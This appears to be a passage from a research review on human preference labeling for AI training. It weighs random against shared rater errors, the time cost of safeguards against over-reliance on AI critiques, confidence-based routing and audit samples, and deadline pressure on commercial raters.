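Even when raters follow a safeguard faithfully, they produce fewer labels, so those labels have to be better by enough to make up for the loss. Whether they are depends mostly on the kind of mistake the safeguard prevents. If raters make random errors, which differ from person to person, a developer can often do as well by collecting more quick labels. If many raters make the same error because they read the same wrong critique, extra labels won't cancel it and may make the result worse.

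### What random errors cost

Suppose careful raters would choose answer B over answer A 60% of the time, ten points above an even split. If raters reverse a quarter of the labels at random, by misreading or clicking the wrong button, B's share falls to 55%, only five points above even. The uncertainty in a measured percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes four times as many labels to detect a lead half as large.

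If a share *e* of two-way labels is wrong at random, one option's expected lead over the other is multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, and *n* labels carry roughly as much information as *n*(1 − 2*e*)² clean ones. At an error rate of 25%, 1,000 labels are worth about 250 clean ones, and at 50% they carry no information.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) derives the same factor for training classifiers, following work by Angluin and Laird from 1988. Random errors shrink the differences between good and bad classifiers by a factor of 1 − 2*e* but keep them in the same order, so with enough data the best one still scores highest. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an AI model on preference labels without a separate reward model. With a correction for the noise, training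 needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels as it would with clean data. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves for a simplified classification problem that no method can improve on this dependence.

The formula gives a break-even point for safeguards. In the earlier illustration, a safeguard lengthened a comparison from 2.5 minutes to 4, which cut output from 24 labels an hour to 15. If a quarter of the quick labels are wrong, an hour of them is worth 24 × 0.5² = 6 clean labels. The 15 slower labels are worth the same when (1 − 2*e*)² = 0.4, which is an error rate of about 18.4%. The safeguard therefore has to prevent more than a quarter of the errors to be worth the extra time.

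The target depends heavily on how good the quick labels are.

| Error rate without the safeguard | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 40% | 37.4% |
| 30% | 24.7% |
| 25% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 12.1% |
| 15% | 5.7% |
| 10% | Impossible |

If quick labels are often wrong, even a small gain in accuracy justifies spending an extra minute and a half on a careful label, but if fewer than about 10.5% of quick labels are wrong, even perfect accuracy would not justify the extra time.

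The same calculation can combine the accuracy and time figures from the experiments in earlier sections. The last column shows the value of an hour of rating after the change, relative to an hour before it.

| Change | Accuracy | Time per label | Relative value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paragraphs instead of an AI explanation (Si and colleagues) | 74% to 73% | 2.5 times as long | 0.37 |
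| Three paragraphs instead of an AI explanation (Irons and colleagues) | 81% to 83% | 1.3 times as long | 0.87 |
| Quotations instead of the full AI output (Jain and colleagues) | 69.8% to 73.3% | Not stated | 1.38 if the time is unchanged |
| Two AI advisers instead of one (Rahman and colleagues) | 60% to 70% | About the same | 4.0 |

By this measure, the two timed evidence checks aren't worth the extra time, and quotations are worthwhile only if they add less than 38% to the time. Debate does very well, partly because the lone adviser in that experiment was wrong half the time and left judges only ten points above chance. But all four figures are calculated as if errors were random, which isn't true when people follow the same AI.

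### When many raters make the same mistake

In the meal experiment described earlier, 64% of people followed the AI's wrong suggestion with ordinary designs and 48% with a forcing step. Suppose those rates applied to raters choosing between two answers after reading a wrong critique. If each rater errs with probability *f*, the chance that a majority of five is wrong is *f*⁵ + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + 10*f*³(1 − *f*)². *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) uses the general form of this formula for combining several people's labels.

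| Raters voting | Majority wrong if 64% follow the critic | Majority wrong if 48% follow the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 70% | 47% |
| 5 | 75% | 46% |
| 11 | 83% | 45% |

At a 64% error rate, each additional pair of raters makes the wrong verdict more likely. At 48%, extra votes help, but only slowly: a majority of eleven raters is just three points more accurate than one rater. The safeguard still helps a vote more than a single label, reducing errors by about 29 points for a majority of five and 16 points for one rater.

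The table assumes that there are two options, that all raters are equally likely to follow the critic, and that they vote independently once they have seen the item. The meal task had about ten options, so someone who ignored the AI could still be wrong. The two-point margin below 50% is also too small to rely on. If the true figure were 52%, voting would make the labels worse even with the safeguard.

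Another assumption is that every wrong critique is equally persuasive. Suppose instead that half of them mislead 90% of raters and the other half mislead 38%. The average is still 64%, but a majority vote of five raters would be wrong on 99% of the first group and 28% of the second. That is about 64% overall, so on average voting would be no better or worse than using a single rater. To predict whether voting will help, a developer therefore needs the error rate for each item, or at least each type of item.

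The results of Si and colleagues illustrate how a few slow labels can be worth more than many quick ones when the quick raters share errors, even if single labels of each kind are almost equally accurate. In the time it takes to get five votes from people who read Wikipedia paragraphs, a developer could get about 13 from people who read ChatGPT's explanation. If votes are independent and accuracy depends only on whether ChatGPT was right, a majority of the 13 quick votes would be right on about 81% of claims, and a majority of the five slow votes on about 86%. The quick majority would be right on nearly every claim that ChatGPT got right, but on only 13% of those it got wrong. Voting would probably help less in practice, because some claims are harder than others.

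### What a reward model learns

A reward model can still learn which response raters prefer when some labels are randomly wrong, because random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. *ROPO* (2024) derives this for DPO. If raters would choose B over A with probability *P* and a share *e* of labels flips at random, the learned probability becomes *P* + (1 − 2*P*)*e*. If *P* is 80% and *e* is 25%, the learned probability is 65%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, B's reward lead falls from about 1.4 points to 0.6, but B still scores higher.

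Suppose the critic falsely reports that B crashes, and 64% of raters choose A. A reward model that fits those labels gives A a lead of about 0.6 points. More labels of the same kind only make the model's estimate of that wrong lead more precise. The labels alone don't show whether raters really preferred A or were misled by a false critique.

The mathematical guarantees have the same limit. Diochnos's version for items of varying difficulty lets the error rate vary between items, but requires it to stay below half on every item. Even when the average error rate is 25%, most raters can be wrong on some items.

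The damage depends on whether the critic's mistakes form a pattern. A reward model receives the prompt and the answers but not the critique. If the mistakes are isolated and unrelated to the answers' content, correct labels on similar comparisons can outweigh them, so new comparisons would help even though extra votes on the same comparison would not. But if the critic wrongly reports a crash whenever an answer uses commonpath, the reward model can learn to score commonpath lower, and the AI model will learn to avoid a secure way of checking folders.

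The second case is a realistic worry. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that reward models tend to memorize erroneous patterns, and that errors in preference data typically depend on the item, with more disagreement over complex or ambiguous prompts. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for a different use of annotations, estimating how well an untried decision rule would have worked. When the annotations are biased, the estimation error approaches a floor set by the bias, however many annotations the researchers buy. In some cases, a few annotations improve the estimate but a larger number makes it worse.

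### Why agreement can mislead

Developers often judge label quality by how often raters agree, but a shared critic can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. Suppose raters working alone are right on 80% of comparisons and make independent mistakes. Two of them will agree on 68% of comparisons. If they then see critiques from a critic that is wrong on 20% of comparisons, and each follows it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, agreement rises to 82% but accuracy drops to 74%.

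The literature review in *Bias in the Loop* criticizes several studies of AI-suggested labels for inferring high quality from agreement between annotators who had all seen the same suggestions. The review also cites evidence that people's errors are more systematic when they correct suggested labels and more random when they label from scratch.

*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of image labeling, found in simulations that measured agreement rose when more annotators followed the same convention. Agreement fell when the group split into sizable opposing camps, even if the group was larger. Having every rater read the same AI critic could raise agreement in the same way as a shared convention. To check whether that agreement reflects good judgment, a developer needs some comparisons with known answers where the critic is wrong.

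### More votes or more comparisons?

A developer collecting quick labels can put several on each comparison or spread them over new ones. Sheng and colleagues compared the two options on 12 standard datasets by flipping labels at random and training decision trees on the result. Neither option was always better. In one example with mushroom data, starting with 100 items and a label error rate of 40%, more labels for the same items improved the model faster than new items did. New items worked better when they started with 50 items and an error rate of 20%. They explain that new items help most while a model is still improving quickly with more data.

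The cost of obtaining a new item also matters. In another test, obtaining an item cost three times as much as labeling it, and 40% of labels were wrong. For the same total cost, five labels per item beat one on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

In preference training, an AI model can usually write new pairs of answers easily, which favors spreading labels over more pairs instead of collecting several for each. If each label has a 25% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of five is wrong about 10% of the time, so by the effective-label formula it is worth about 0.63 clean labels. The same five votes spread over five comparisons are worth 1.25. A majority vote loses information because it treats a 3–2 split the same as a unanimous verdict. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019), however, finds that in theory voting needs only slightly more labels in total than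 labeling each item once.

An experiment on real labels also supports spreading them across items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used three collections of conversations with emotion labels and simulated 15 combinations of conditions and budgets. Spreading labels did better than adding more to the same items in all 15, and significantly better in 14. Extra labels on the same item still helped, but the first improved predictions about three times as much as the second.

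Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google reached a different answer for evaluation, which uses human ratings to compare two finished AI models. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) built a simulator from datasets with several human ratings per item, including social media comments rated for toxicity and chatbot conversations rated for safety. The simulator generates human ratings and the outputs of two models, one of which matches the human ratings better by design. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and measured how reliably a statistical test detected the difference between the models.

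For every dataset, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough on at least one measure of performance, nearly always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) summarize the work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and say that the customary three to five raters are often too few. The best split between items and raters depends on the measure, since adding items is generally better for testing whether a model matches the majority verdict, while adding raters is better for testing whether it matches the whole range of opinion.

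A later study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), found that even more raters are needed once the simulation accounts for each rater's habits across items. By one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 for the safety conversations and from 9 to 20 for the toxic comments.

These numbers don't apply directly to reward-model training, which can learn from many comparisons with one label each. They also don't measure anchoring, because the simulator treats the spread of human ratings as the standard a model should match. If all the raters had read the same wrong critique, ten or a hundred of them would precisely measure a mix of their own opinions and the critic's influence.

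### Quality against quantity in preference data

The most detailed test on preference data comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and used people and AI models to check, filter and relabel them. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only about 290,000 checked pairs, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

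That comparison was between checked data and whatever was available online, so it is weak evidence about ordinary paid raters. In a smaller, more relevant experiment, the same annotators labeled three similar sets of pairs in three different ways, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

| How people labeled the pairs | Average benchmark score | Gain over the starting model |
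|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| With AI-written notes on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Full checking procedure with outside tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

The full procedure resembles an evidence check. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants but couldn't leave the decision to them. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before relabeling, which could account for the 0.4-point gain from quick labels but is much too small to explain the 3.2-point gain. The experiment can't separate the effects of the search results and the AI assistants, and it didn't include a deliberately wrong critic.

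It also leaves unclear how much time the procedure takes. Annotation took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes a pair and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70, but Liu and colleagues don't give separate times for the three methods. The effective-label formula gives a rough estimate of how much extra time would be worthwhile. People working without AI tools matched the fully checked labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If the checked labels are all correct and the errors in the quick labels are random, one checked label is worth about 2.6 quick ones on objective pairs and 3.7 on subjective pairs. The procedure could then take up to 2.6 times as long on objective pairs before quick labels became a better use of the time. That limit would be lower if the checked labels also contain errors, and higher if the quick labels share errors.

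Theory also supports spending more effort on each label when rater time is scarce. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes comparisons in which the winning answer is the best of several candidates. Choosing from more candidates takes more work but makes each comparison more informative. In this analysis, the extra work is often worthwhile when people supply the labels, because they can supply only a limited number. When AI judges make labels cheap, the paper recommends collecting more comparisons with fewer candidates each.

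Careful labels are worth still more if a developer can extend them to other items automatically. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used 500 human labels to train a small classifier on an AI model's internal activity, then used the classifier to label many more pairs. Training on the classifier's labels worked about as well as training on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels. The classifier would presumably also spread any pattern of errors in the original 500 labels, so it is more important to get those right.

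### The best case for volume

Training can tolerate a lot of random error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers added noise that reversed 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels. Performance still followed the same trend with model size, though less closely, and the researchers suspect that the trend needs more comparisons to emerge cleanly. If the errors had been spread evenly, the formula would make all 300,000 labels worth only about 32,000 clean ones, which was evidently enough for the trend to appear.

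Developers can also correct for random errors during training. Chowdhury and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels on 10,000 comparisons of movie reviews. Their method gives each label its usual weight but subtracts a smaller weight for the opposite label, so random errors cancel on average. The corrected model scored 0.99 out of 1, the same as a model trained on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. When they trained a reward model first, the correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94. Writing positive reviews is an easy task, though, and the researchers introduced the errors themselves. The correction also assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it couldn't remove the effect of a critic that misleads raters about particular kinds of answers.

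Collecting more labels also allows for more raters, which matters when people's tastes differ. The effective-label formula counts a minority opinion as an error, even though a rater who prefers a blunt answer to a polite one hasn't made a mistake. Quick judgments from many people can show how opinion divides, which one person's careful judgment can't. A critic undermines this benefit if it pulls everyone toward the same view, so the argument for more raters is strongest when they judge without one.

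The other advantage of volume is coverage of rare prompts. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected, brainstorming made up 0.16% of prompts and role-playing 0.37%. With the same mix, the 24,000 quick labels in the earlier illustration would include about 38 on brainstorming and 89 on role-playing, and the 15,000 slower labels would include about 24 and 56. A reward model may learn little about brainstorming from 24 careful labels, but 38 quick ones are hardly better. A developer who knows that brainstorming is rare can include more of it without rushing the raters.

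## Should every comparison get the safeguard, or only some?

Applying the safeguard only to comparisons where the critic is likely to be wrong saves most of the added time, but those comparisons are hard to find. Low AI confidence is the usual signal, and in the best-documented case it missed about half of the AI's errors. A developer who uses such a signal therefore also needs to apply the safeguard to a random sample of comparisons, to measure what the signal misses.

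### Guard everything or guard a few?

The main reason to apply the safeguard to every comparison is that nobody knows in advance which critiques are wrong. In the Python example, the false crash report sounded as expert as the true report about /safedir. A developer with a reliable way to tell them apart could have deleted the false one.

Giving raters the same task on every prompt also makes labels easier to compare. If raters get the safeguard only on difficult prompts and reject more critiques there, the developer can't tell whether the critic is worse on those prompts or the safeguard made raters more skeptical.

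Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran into similar problems in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which compared raters with and without AI help on 3,957 safety-related questions. On one set of factual questions, leftover data from an earlier stage gave the unaided group 7.26 answers per question, against about 3.15 for the groups with help. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the extra answers reversed the apparent effect of AI help. On another set, the software discarded a quarter of the unaided group's answers because of their format, but almost none from one of the assisted groups, whose screen constrained how people could answer. The researchers found and corrected both problems, but a labeling firm running two versions of a task could easily miss them.

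One reason to guard only some comparisons is that most critiques are right. If the critic is wrong on one comparison in ten, guarding every comparison spends nine-tenths of the added time on those where the critic is right. In the earlier illustration, guarding every comparison cut output from 24 labels an hour to 15, while guarding a fifth of them would cut it only to about 21. Selective guarding also limits under-reliance, since the safeguard can lead raters to reject good advice only on the comparisons where it is used.

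### A decision rule

Let *q* be the chance that the critic is wrong on a comparison and *L* the harm of a wrong label in dollars. Let *r* be the safeguard's reduction in over-reliance, meaning the drop in the share of wrong critiques that raters follow. Let *u* be its increase in under-reliance, meaning the rise in the share of right critiques that they reject. The safeguard prevents a wrong label with probability *qr* and causes one with probability (1 − *q*)*u*. It is worth adding when

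*qrL* − (1 − *q*)*uL* > cost of the added time.

Suppose the safeguard adds 1.5 minutes and raters earn $20 an hour, so each use costs 50 cents. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing steps cut over-reliance on the key ingredient from 64% to 48%, so *r* = 0.16. The table shows how large *L* must be if the safeguard causes no under-reliance and if it causes five percentage points, roughly what the meal results imply.

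| Chance the critic is wrong | Minimum *L* if *u* = 0 | Minimum *L* if *u* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $62 | Never worthwhile |
| 10% | $31 | Never worthwhile |
| 20% | $16 | Never worthwhile |
| 30% | $10 | $38 |
| 40% | $8 | $15 |

When the critic is usually right, even a little under-reliance can make the safeguard do more harm than good. With *u* at 0.05, the safeguard causes more wrong labels than it prevents unless *q* is above *u*/(*r* + *u*), or about 24%. Below that point, higher stakes make the safeguard more harmful.

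The value of *L* depends on the kind of error. If errors are random, *L* is the cost of the extra labels needed to offset one wrong label. By the effective-label formula from the previous section, that takes about 4/(1 − 2*e*) labels, or eight when the error rate *e* is 25%. At the illustration's 2.5 minutes each, eight labels cost about $6.70, so the safeguard would cost slightly more than it saves even where the critic is wrong 40% of the time. The case for the safeguard is stronger when errors are shared, because extra labels don't remove them. *L* then depends on the damage to the trained model, which is much harder to price.

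### What low confidence catches and misses

Jain and colleagues tested confidence-based routing on all 1,918 sentences in their fact-checking set. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to human raters. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the full set, and a majority vote of raters alone was right on 80.6%. Routing raised accuracy to 89.3% with unaided raters and to 91.3% with raters who saw search results and quotations.

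Those percentages also show how many errors the routing could not reach.

| | Sent to raters | Left to the AI | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 280 | 1,638 | 1,918 |
| AI errors (calculated) | About 111 | About 125 | About 236 |
| AI error rate | 39.5% | 7.6% | 12.3% |

The signal was useful, since 15% of the sentences contained 47% of the errors. But raters never saw about 125 high-confidence errors, so even perfect raters could have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. These unseen errors made up roughly three-quarters of those that remained after routing with evidence.

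If the safeguard costs 50 cents and there is no under-reliance, the decision rule favors using it when the harm of a wrong label, *L*, is at least about $8 for the low-confidence sentences and $41 for the rest. A developer who puts that harm at $20 should guard only the 280 low-confidence sentences and accept the errors in the rest, while one who puts it at $50 should guard everything.

The gains may be smaller elsewhere. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on. Some of the raters who saw evidence had also practiced in earlier rounds. In a later round, practiced raters without AI help brought routed accuracy to 90.3%, so practice could explain some of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%.

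Later studies had much less success relying on confidence. Xu and colleagues, who tested AI help on diverse tasks, raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3% with their best routing method, and their study was too small to establish a gain that slight. People were right where the AI was wrong on just 8.9% of questions, which left little to gain from routing.

Confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were wrong. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On tasks about detecting deception, it was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

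Routing could have helped more in the larger study by Shi and colleagues. A group of three unaided raters was right and Anthropic's Sonnet model was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence signal and human–AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing method for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the raters. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, well above chance but apparently not enough for routing to improve accuracy.

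Shi and colleagues found that AI help made raters more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Routing removed most of the benefit, because the system already took the AI's answer in most cases when the AI was right, but some of the harm remained. A developer who routes by confidence should therefore care most about how raters perform when the AI is wrong.

### Forcing thought only when the AI is unsure

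Ashktorab and colleagues at IBM recommend using cognitive-forcing steps only when the AI does not show high confidence. They base this on the pattern described earlier, in which people who sometimes had to write an answer first seemed to rely on the AI more when they didn't have to. The study didn't test the recommended policy, which may have a drawback. If, as they suggest, skipping the step makes raters rely on the AI more, skipping it whenever the AI is confident would make them rely most on confident critiques, including the wrong ones.

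The DeepMind figures suggest how large this side effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of the forcing step. Suppose raters saw the AI's verdict on all 1,918 sentences and had a forcing step only on the 280 where confidence was low. With *r* at 0.16, the step would prevent about 18 wrong labels. If over-reliance on the other sentences rose by 14 points, raters would follow the AI on about 18 more of its 125 confident errors, leaving no net gain. The gap in the IBM study was 19 points, though it could have been due to chance.

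Raters may also learn to treat the safeguard's absence as a sign that the critique is sound. If critiques are wrong 40% of the time when the safeguard appears and 8% of the time when it doesn't, that inference is usually correct, but it makes the remaining errors harder to catch.

Another option is to hide unreliable critiques. This saves reading time and removes the anchor, though raters may then take longer to find flaws themselves. Jain and colleagues' unaided raters were more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

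### High stakes and disagreement

A developer usually knows which comparisons have high stakes before any rater sees them, such as those involving medical advice or computer security, or those in a test that decides whether a model is ready for release. The decision rule favors using the safeguard for these comparisons even when the critic is fairly reliable, as long as the safeguard causes little under-reliance.

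If the two kinds of mistake do different amounts of harm, the rule needs a separate *L* for each. Suppose a critic approves an AI agent's plan and has a 5% chance of being wrong. Accepting an unsafe plan does $500 of harm, while rejecting a safe one does $10. With *r* at 0.16 and *u* at 0.05, the safeguard prevents an average of $4.00 of harm per plan and causes 48 cents, so it is worth 50 cents. If both mistakes did equal harm, the safeguard would not be worthwhile at that error rate, however large the harm.

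This is a realistic problem for safety work. When Shi and colleagues had people judge detailed plans for AI agents, unaided groups correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans. Groups with AI help correctly judged 81.2% or 84.9% of them, depending on the type of help, although they did better on the safe plans. The researchers can't be sure that the help caused these differences, because they have no record of assigning people to the groups at random.

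A developer can't tell from a comparison's stakes whether its critique is wrong, so it might look for disagreement between raters instead. This works badly when the raters have read the same critique. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that each rater follows the critic 90% of the time, whether the critic is right or wrong. Two raters will then disagree on 18% of comparisons in either case. Using the safeguard only where raters disagree would be no better than using it on a random 18% of comparisons, and it would require a second label on every comparison. Both raters would choose the wrong answer on 81% of the comparisons with a wrong critique.

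The results from Shi and colleagues fit this pattern. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of three raters reached the right answer 36.7% of the time unaided, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw three possible answers suggested by Sonnet. Accuracy was similarly lower with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini, at 21.8% compared with 36.2%. Agreement among raters, with an AUROC of 0.64, was also a weaker sign of a right answer than Sonnet's confidence.

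A rater's disagreement with the critic is more informative when the rater hasn't read the critique. Suppose unaided raters are right 80% of the time and the critic is wrong on 10% of comparisons. Unaided verdicts would conflict with 80% of the wrong critiques and 20% of the right ones. That means 26% of comparisons would have a conflict, and the critic would be wrong in 31% of those. The developer could reserve a slow evidence check for these conflicts and still catch most of the critic's errors.

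This policy still requires an unaided verdict on every comparison, so raters answer first on everything and only a second safeguard is targeted. Using another AI model in place of the unaided rater would be cheaper but less effective, because it would be more likely to share the critiquing model's errors. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with each other, compared with 0.41 with people's.

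### Safeguards that depend on the rater

A developer can also vary the safeguard according to how much the rater trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) had laypeople answer science questions and doctors make diagnoses, with each person solving 30 problems with a simulated AI. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower.

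The researchers then tested notes explaining why the AI might be wrong. One group saw a note on every problem, and another saw one only when their trust was above 8. The targeted notes reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23% compared with no notes, across three versions of the task. Constant notes generally helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with constant notes than with none, perhaps because they had stopped reading them carefully. This is some of the best evidence that showing a safeguard less often can make it work better. However, the groups had only 20 or 30 people each, and the significance tests compared the targeted notes with no notes, not with constant ones.

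In the science task, participants also made better use of the AI's advice when they had to wait ten seconds after seeing it before they could answer. The pause applied only when trust was above 8, so it added no time to the other problems. A ten-second message saying that the AI was "thinking", shown when trust was low, did not help.

This design would be difficult to copy in commercial labeling. Participants learned the correct answer after every problem, but a developer pays raters because it doesn't know the correct answers. Asking about trust after every item would also take time, and the researchers couldn't infer trust well from behavior alone. A developer could perhaps ask every 20 items and include some comparisons with known answers, but the researchers didn't test that.

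*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that chooses the type of help a person gets on each item: no help, a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, or help on request. The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen types of help as they picked exercises for fictional characters. From the results, the program learned which type led to the most accurate answers, given factors such as the AI's uncertainty and the person's need for cognition.

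In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, this program led to more accurate answers than always giving a recommendation and explanation. In the first, participants high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the program's choices, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. The program tended to give no help where the AI was wrong and a full recommendation where it was right. This supports sometimes hiding the critique, but the program needed a signal that the AI might be wrong, and a critic's confident errors may not provide one.

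### Choosing which preference labels people should provide

Routing can also decide whether a person needs to label a comparison at all. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method at Microsoft that uses a reward model to find suspicious AI labels:

1. An AI model labels every pair of answers.
2. A reward model learns from those labels, then scores the same pairs.
3. Where its scores strongly support the AI's label, the method keeps the label.
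4. Where they strongly contradict it, the method reverses the label automatically.
5. People label pairs from the next most doubtful region, and a new reward model trains on their labels and the trusted AI labels. The process then repeats.

The researchers tested this on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness and on summaries of online posts. People supplied 6% of the labels for the conversations and 7% for the summaries. The reward model's accuracy was 89.6% on the conversations, compared with GPT-4o's 74.7%, and 88.0% on the summaries, compared with 78.8%. Each human label improved accuracy about 16 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen comparison for the conversations, and five times as much for the summaries.

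The benefit carried over to the trained models. On the conversations, a model trained with the targeted labels beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model trained with the same number of randomly placed human labels and 55.7% for one trained with human labels throughout.

These results strongly support targeting scarce rater time, with two reservations. The human labels came from existing datasets, so they don't show how raters would behave with a critique in view. The method also looks for AI labels that conflict with the general pattern of the data, but if an AI labeler wrongly prefers answers without commonpath every time, the reward model can learn that preference, and the wrong labels will then look trustworthy. To check for serious problems, people review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, drawn from the trusted region. That might reveal an AI that has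 misunderstood the whole task, but it could easily miss an error confined to one kind of answer.

The 2026 study by Shi and colleagues suggests that sending a comparison to a person helps little if the person sees the AI's suggestions. It included 800 comparisons from a test of emotional intelligence in AI replies. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 16% of the time, even though they didn't know which one Sonnet had ranked first.

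### Adding a random guarded sample

With any of these triggers, a developer who guards only the flagged comparisons learns little about the rest. Shi and colleagues warn that confidence-based routing may keep confidently wrong answers away from human review. Guarding a random sample of the unflagged comparisons addresses this, because the developer doesn't have to predict where the critic will fail.

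Suppose a developer has 20,000 comparisons and applies the safeguard to the 15% with the lowest confidence, plus a random 400 of the remaining 17,000. At 1.5 minutes per comparison, safeguarding these 3,400 takes 85 hours and costs $1,700. Safeguarding all 20,000 would take 500 hours and cost $10,000.

If the critic is wrong on 7.6% of the unflagged comparisons, as the AI was in the DeepMind study, it would produce about 1,300 wrong critiques. A sample of 400 would usually give an estimated error rate between 5% and 10%, if the guarded raters were always right. The developer could then use that estimate to apply the decision rule to the unflagged comparisons. With the 50-cent safeguard and no under-reliance, an error rate of 7.6% would justify guarding all of them if a wrong label does $50 of harm, but not if it does $30.

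Guarded raters sometimes make mistakes, so the rate at which they reject critiques can differ from the critic's error rate, *q*. If they reject a share *s* of wrong critiques and a share *m* of right ones, their overall rejection rate is *p* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*m*, which gives *q* = (*p* − *m*)/(*s* − *m*). The developer can estimate *s* and *m* by mixing in comparisons with known answers, paired with critiques that are deliberately right or wrong.

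Because of this correction, a weak safeguard is a poor tool for auditing the critic. If raters using the safeguard still follow 48% of wrong critiques, as in the meal experiment, and reject 5% of right ones, a sample of 400 comparisons estimates the critic's error rate only to within about six percentage points either way. If a more thorough check catches 90% of wrong critiques and rejects 2% of right ones, the margin falls to about three points. The random sample therefore warrants a slower, more careful procedure than the flagged comparisons. Ten extra minutes for each of the 400 would add only 67 hours.

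Random selection also weakens part of the argument for a uniform task. Each audited comparison represents 42.5 unflagged ones, so the developer can weight the results to estimate the critic's error rate over all 20,000 comparisons. However, the training labels would still come from two different procedures.

An average can also hide errors concentrated in one kind of answer. If the 17,000 comparisons were split evenly among 20 kinds of prompt, the sample would include only about 20 of each. If a critic is wrong whenever an answer uses `commonpath`, the developer could miss the pattern unless they look at what the audited errors have in common and then draw a second sample from the kinds of answer where those errors appear.

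## How does cost pressure wear safeguards down in commercial labeling?

A developer can decide which comparisons need a safeguard, but it often pays outside vendors for the rating work, and they set the raters' deadlines and pay. If a vendor adds an evidence check without extending the deadline, raters see the check on their screens but have no time to do it.

Raters' accounts and internal documents show the deadlines fairly clearly, especially for contractors who rate Google's AI products. The effect of those deadlines on the labels is much less clear, because neither Google nor its vendors seem to have published measurements of label quality from before and after a deadline changed. The accounts also contain little about critiques, so most claims about the effect on safeguards are inferences.

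The most detailed account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) produced with the advocacy group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America. They surveyed 160 US data workers from at least 28 vendors and interviewed 15 of them. The unions recruited people through social media and workers' own networks while campaigning for better conditions, so dissatisfied workers are probably overrepresented. The survey is good evidence that certain practices exist at several firms, but weak evidence of how common they are.

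### Timers leave little room for evidence

In 2023, contractors who rated Google's chatbot Bard had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to internal documents cited by Alba (2023) in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*. Raters were supposed to look for misleading content using their current knowledge or a "quick web search", and the guidelines didn't require a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. One example in the instructions concerned the right dose of a blood-pressure drug.

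Two years later, a contractor on Google projects told CWA that she checked facts all day, that she had five minutes per task, and that her times were closely monitored. In the survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of them felt this was often too short for accurate work.

Jain and colleagues' raters took about four minutes to judge a single sentence, even with search results and quotations supplied. In the experiment with source links, people who opened a link spent about two minutes on a question. A five-minute limit therefore leaves time to check one or two claims, and a three-minute limit leaves time for one at most. If an answer contains six claims and the critic has judged them all, the quickest way to finish is to accept its verdicts on the claims the rater hasn't checked.

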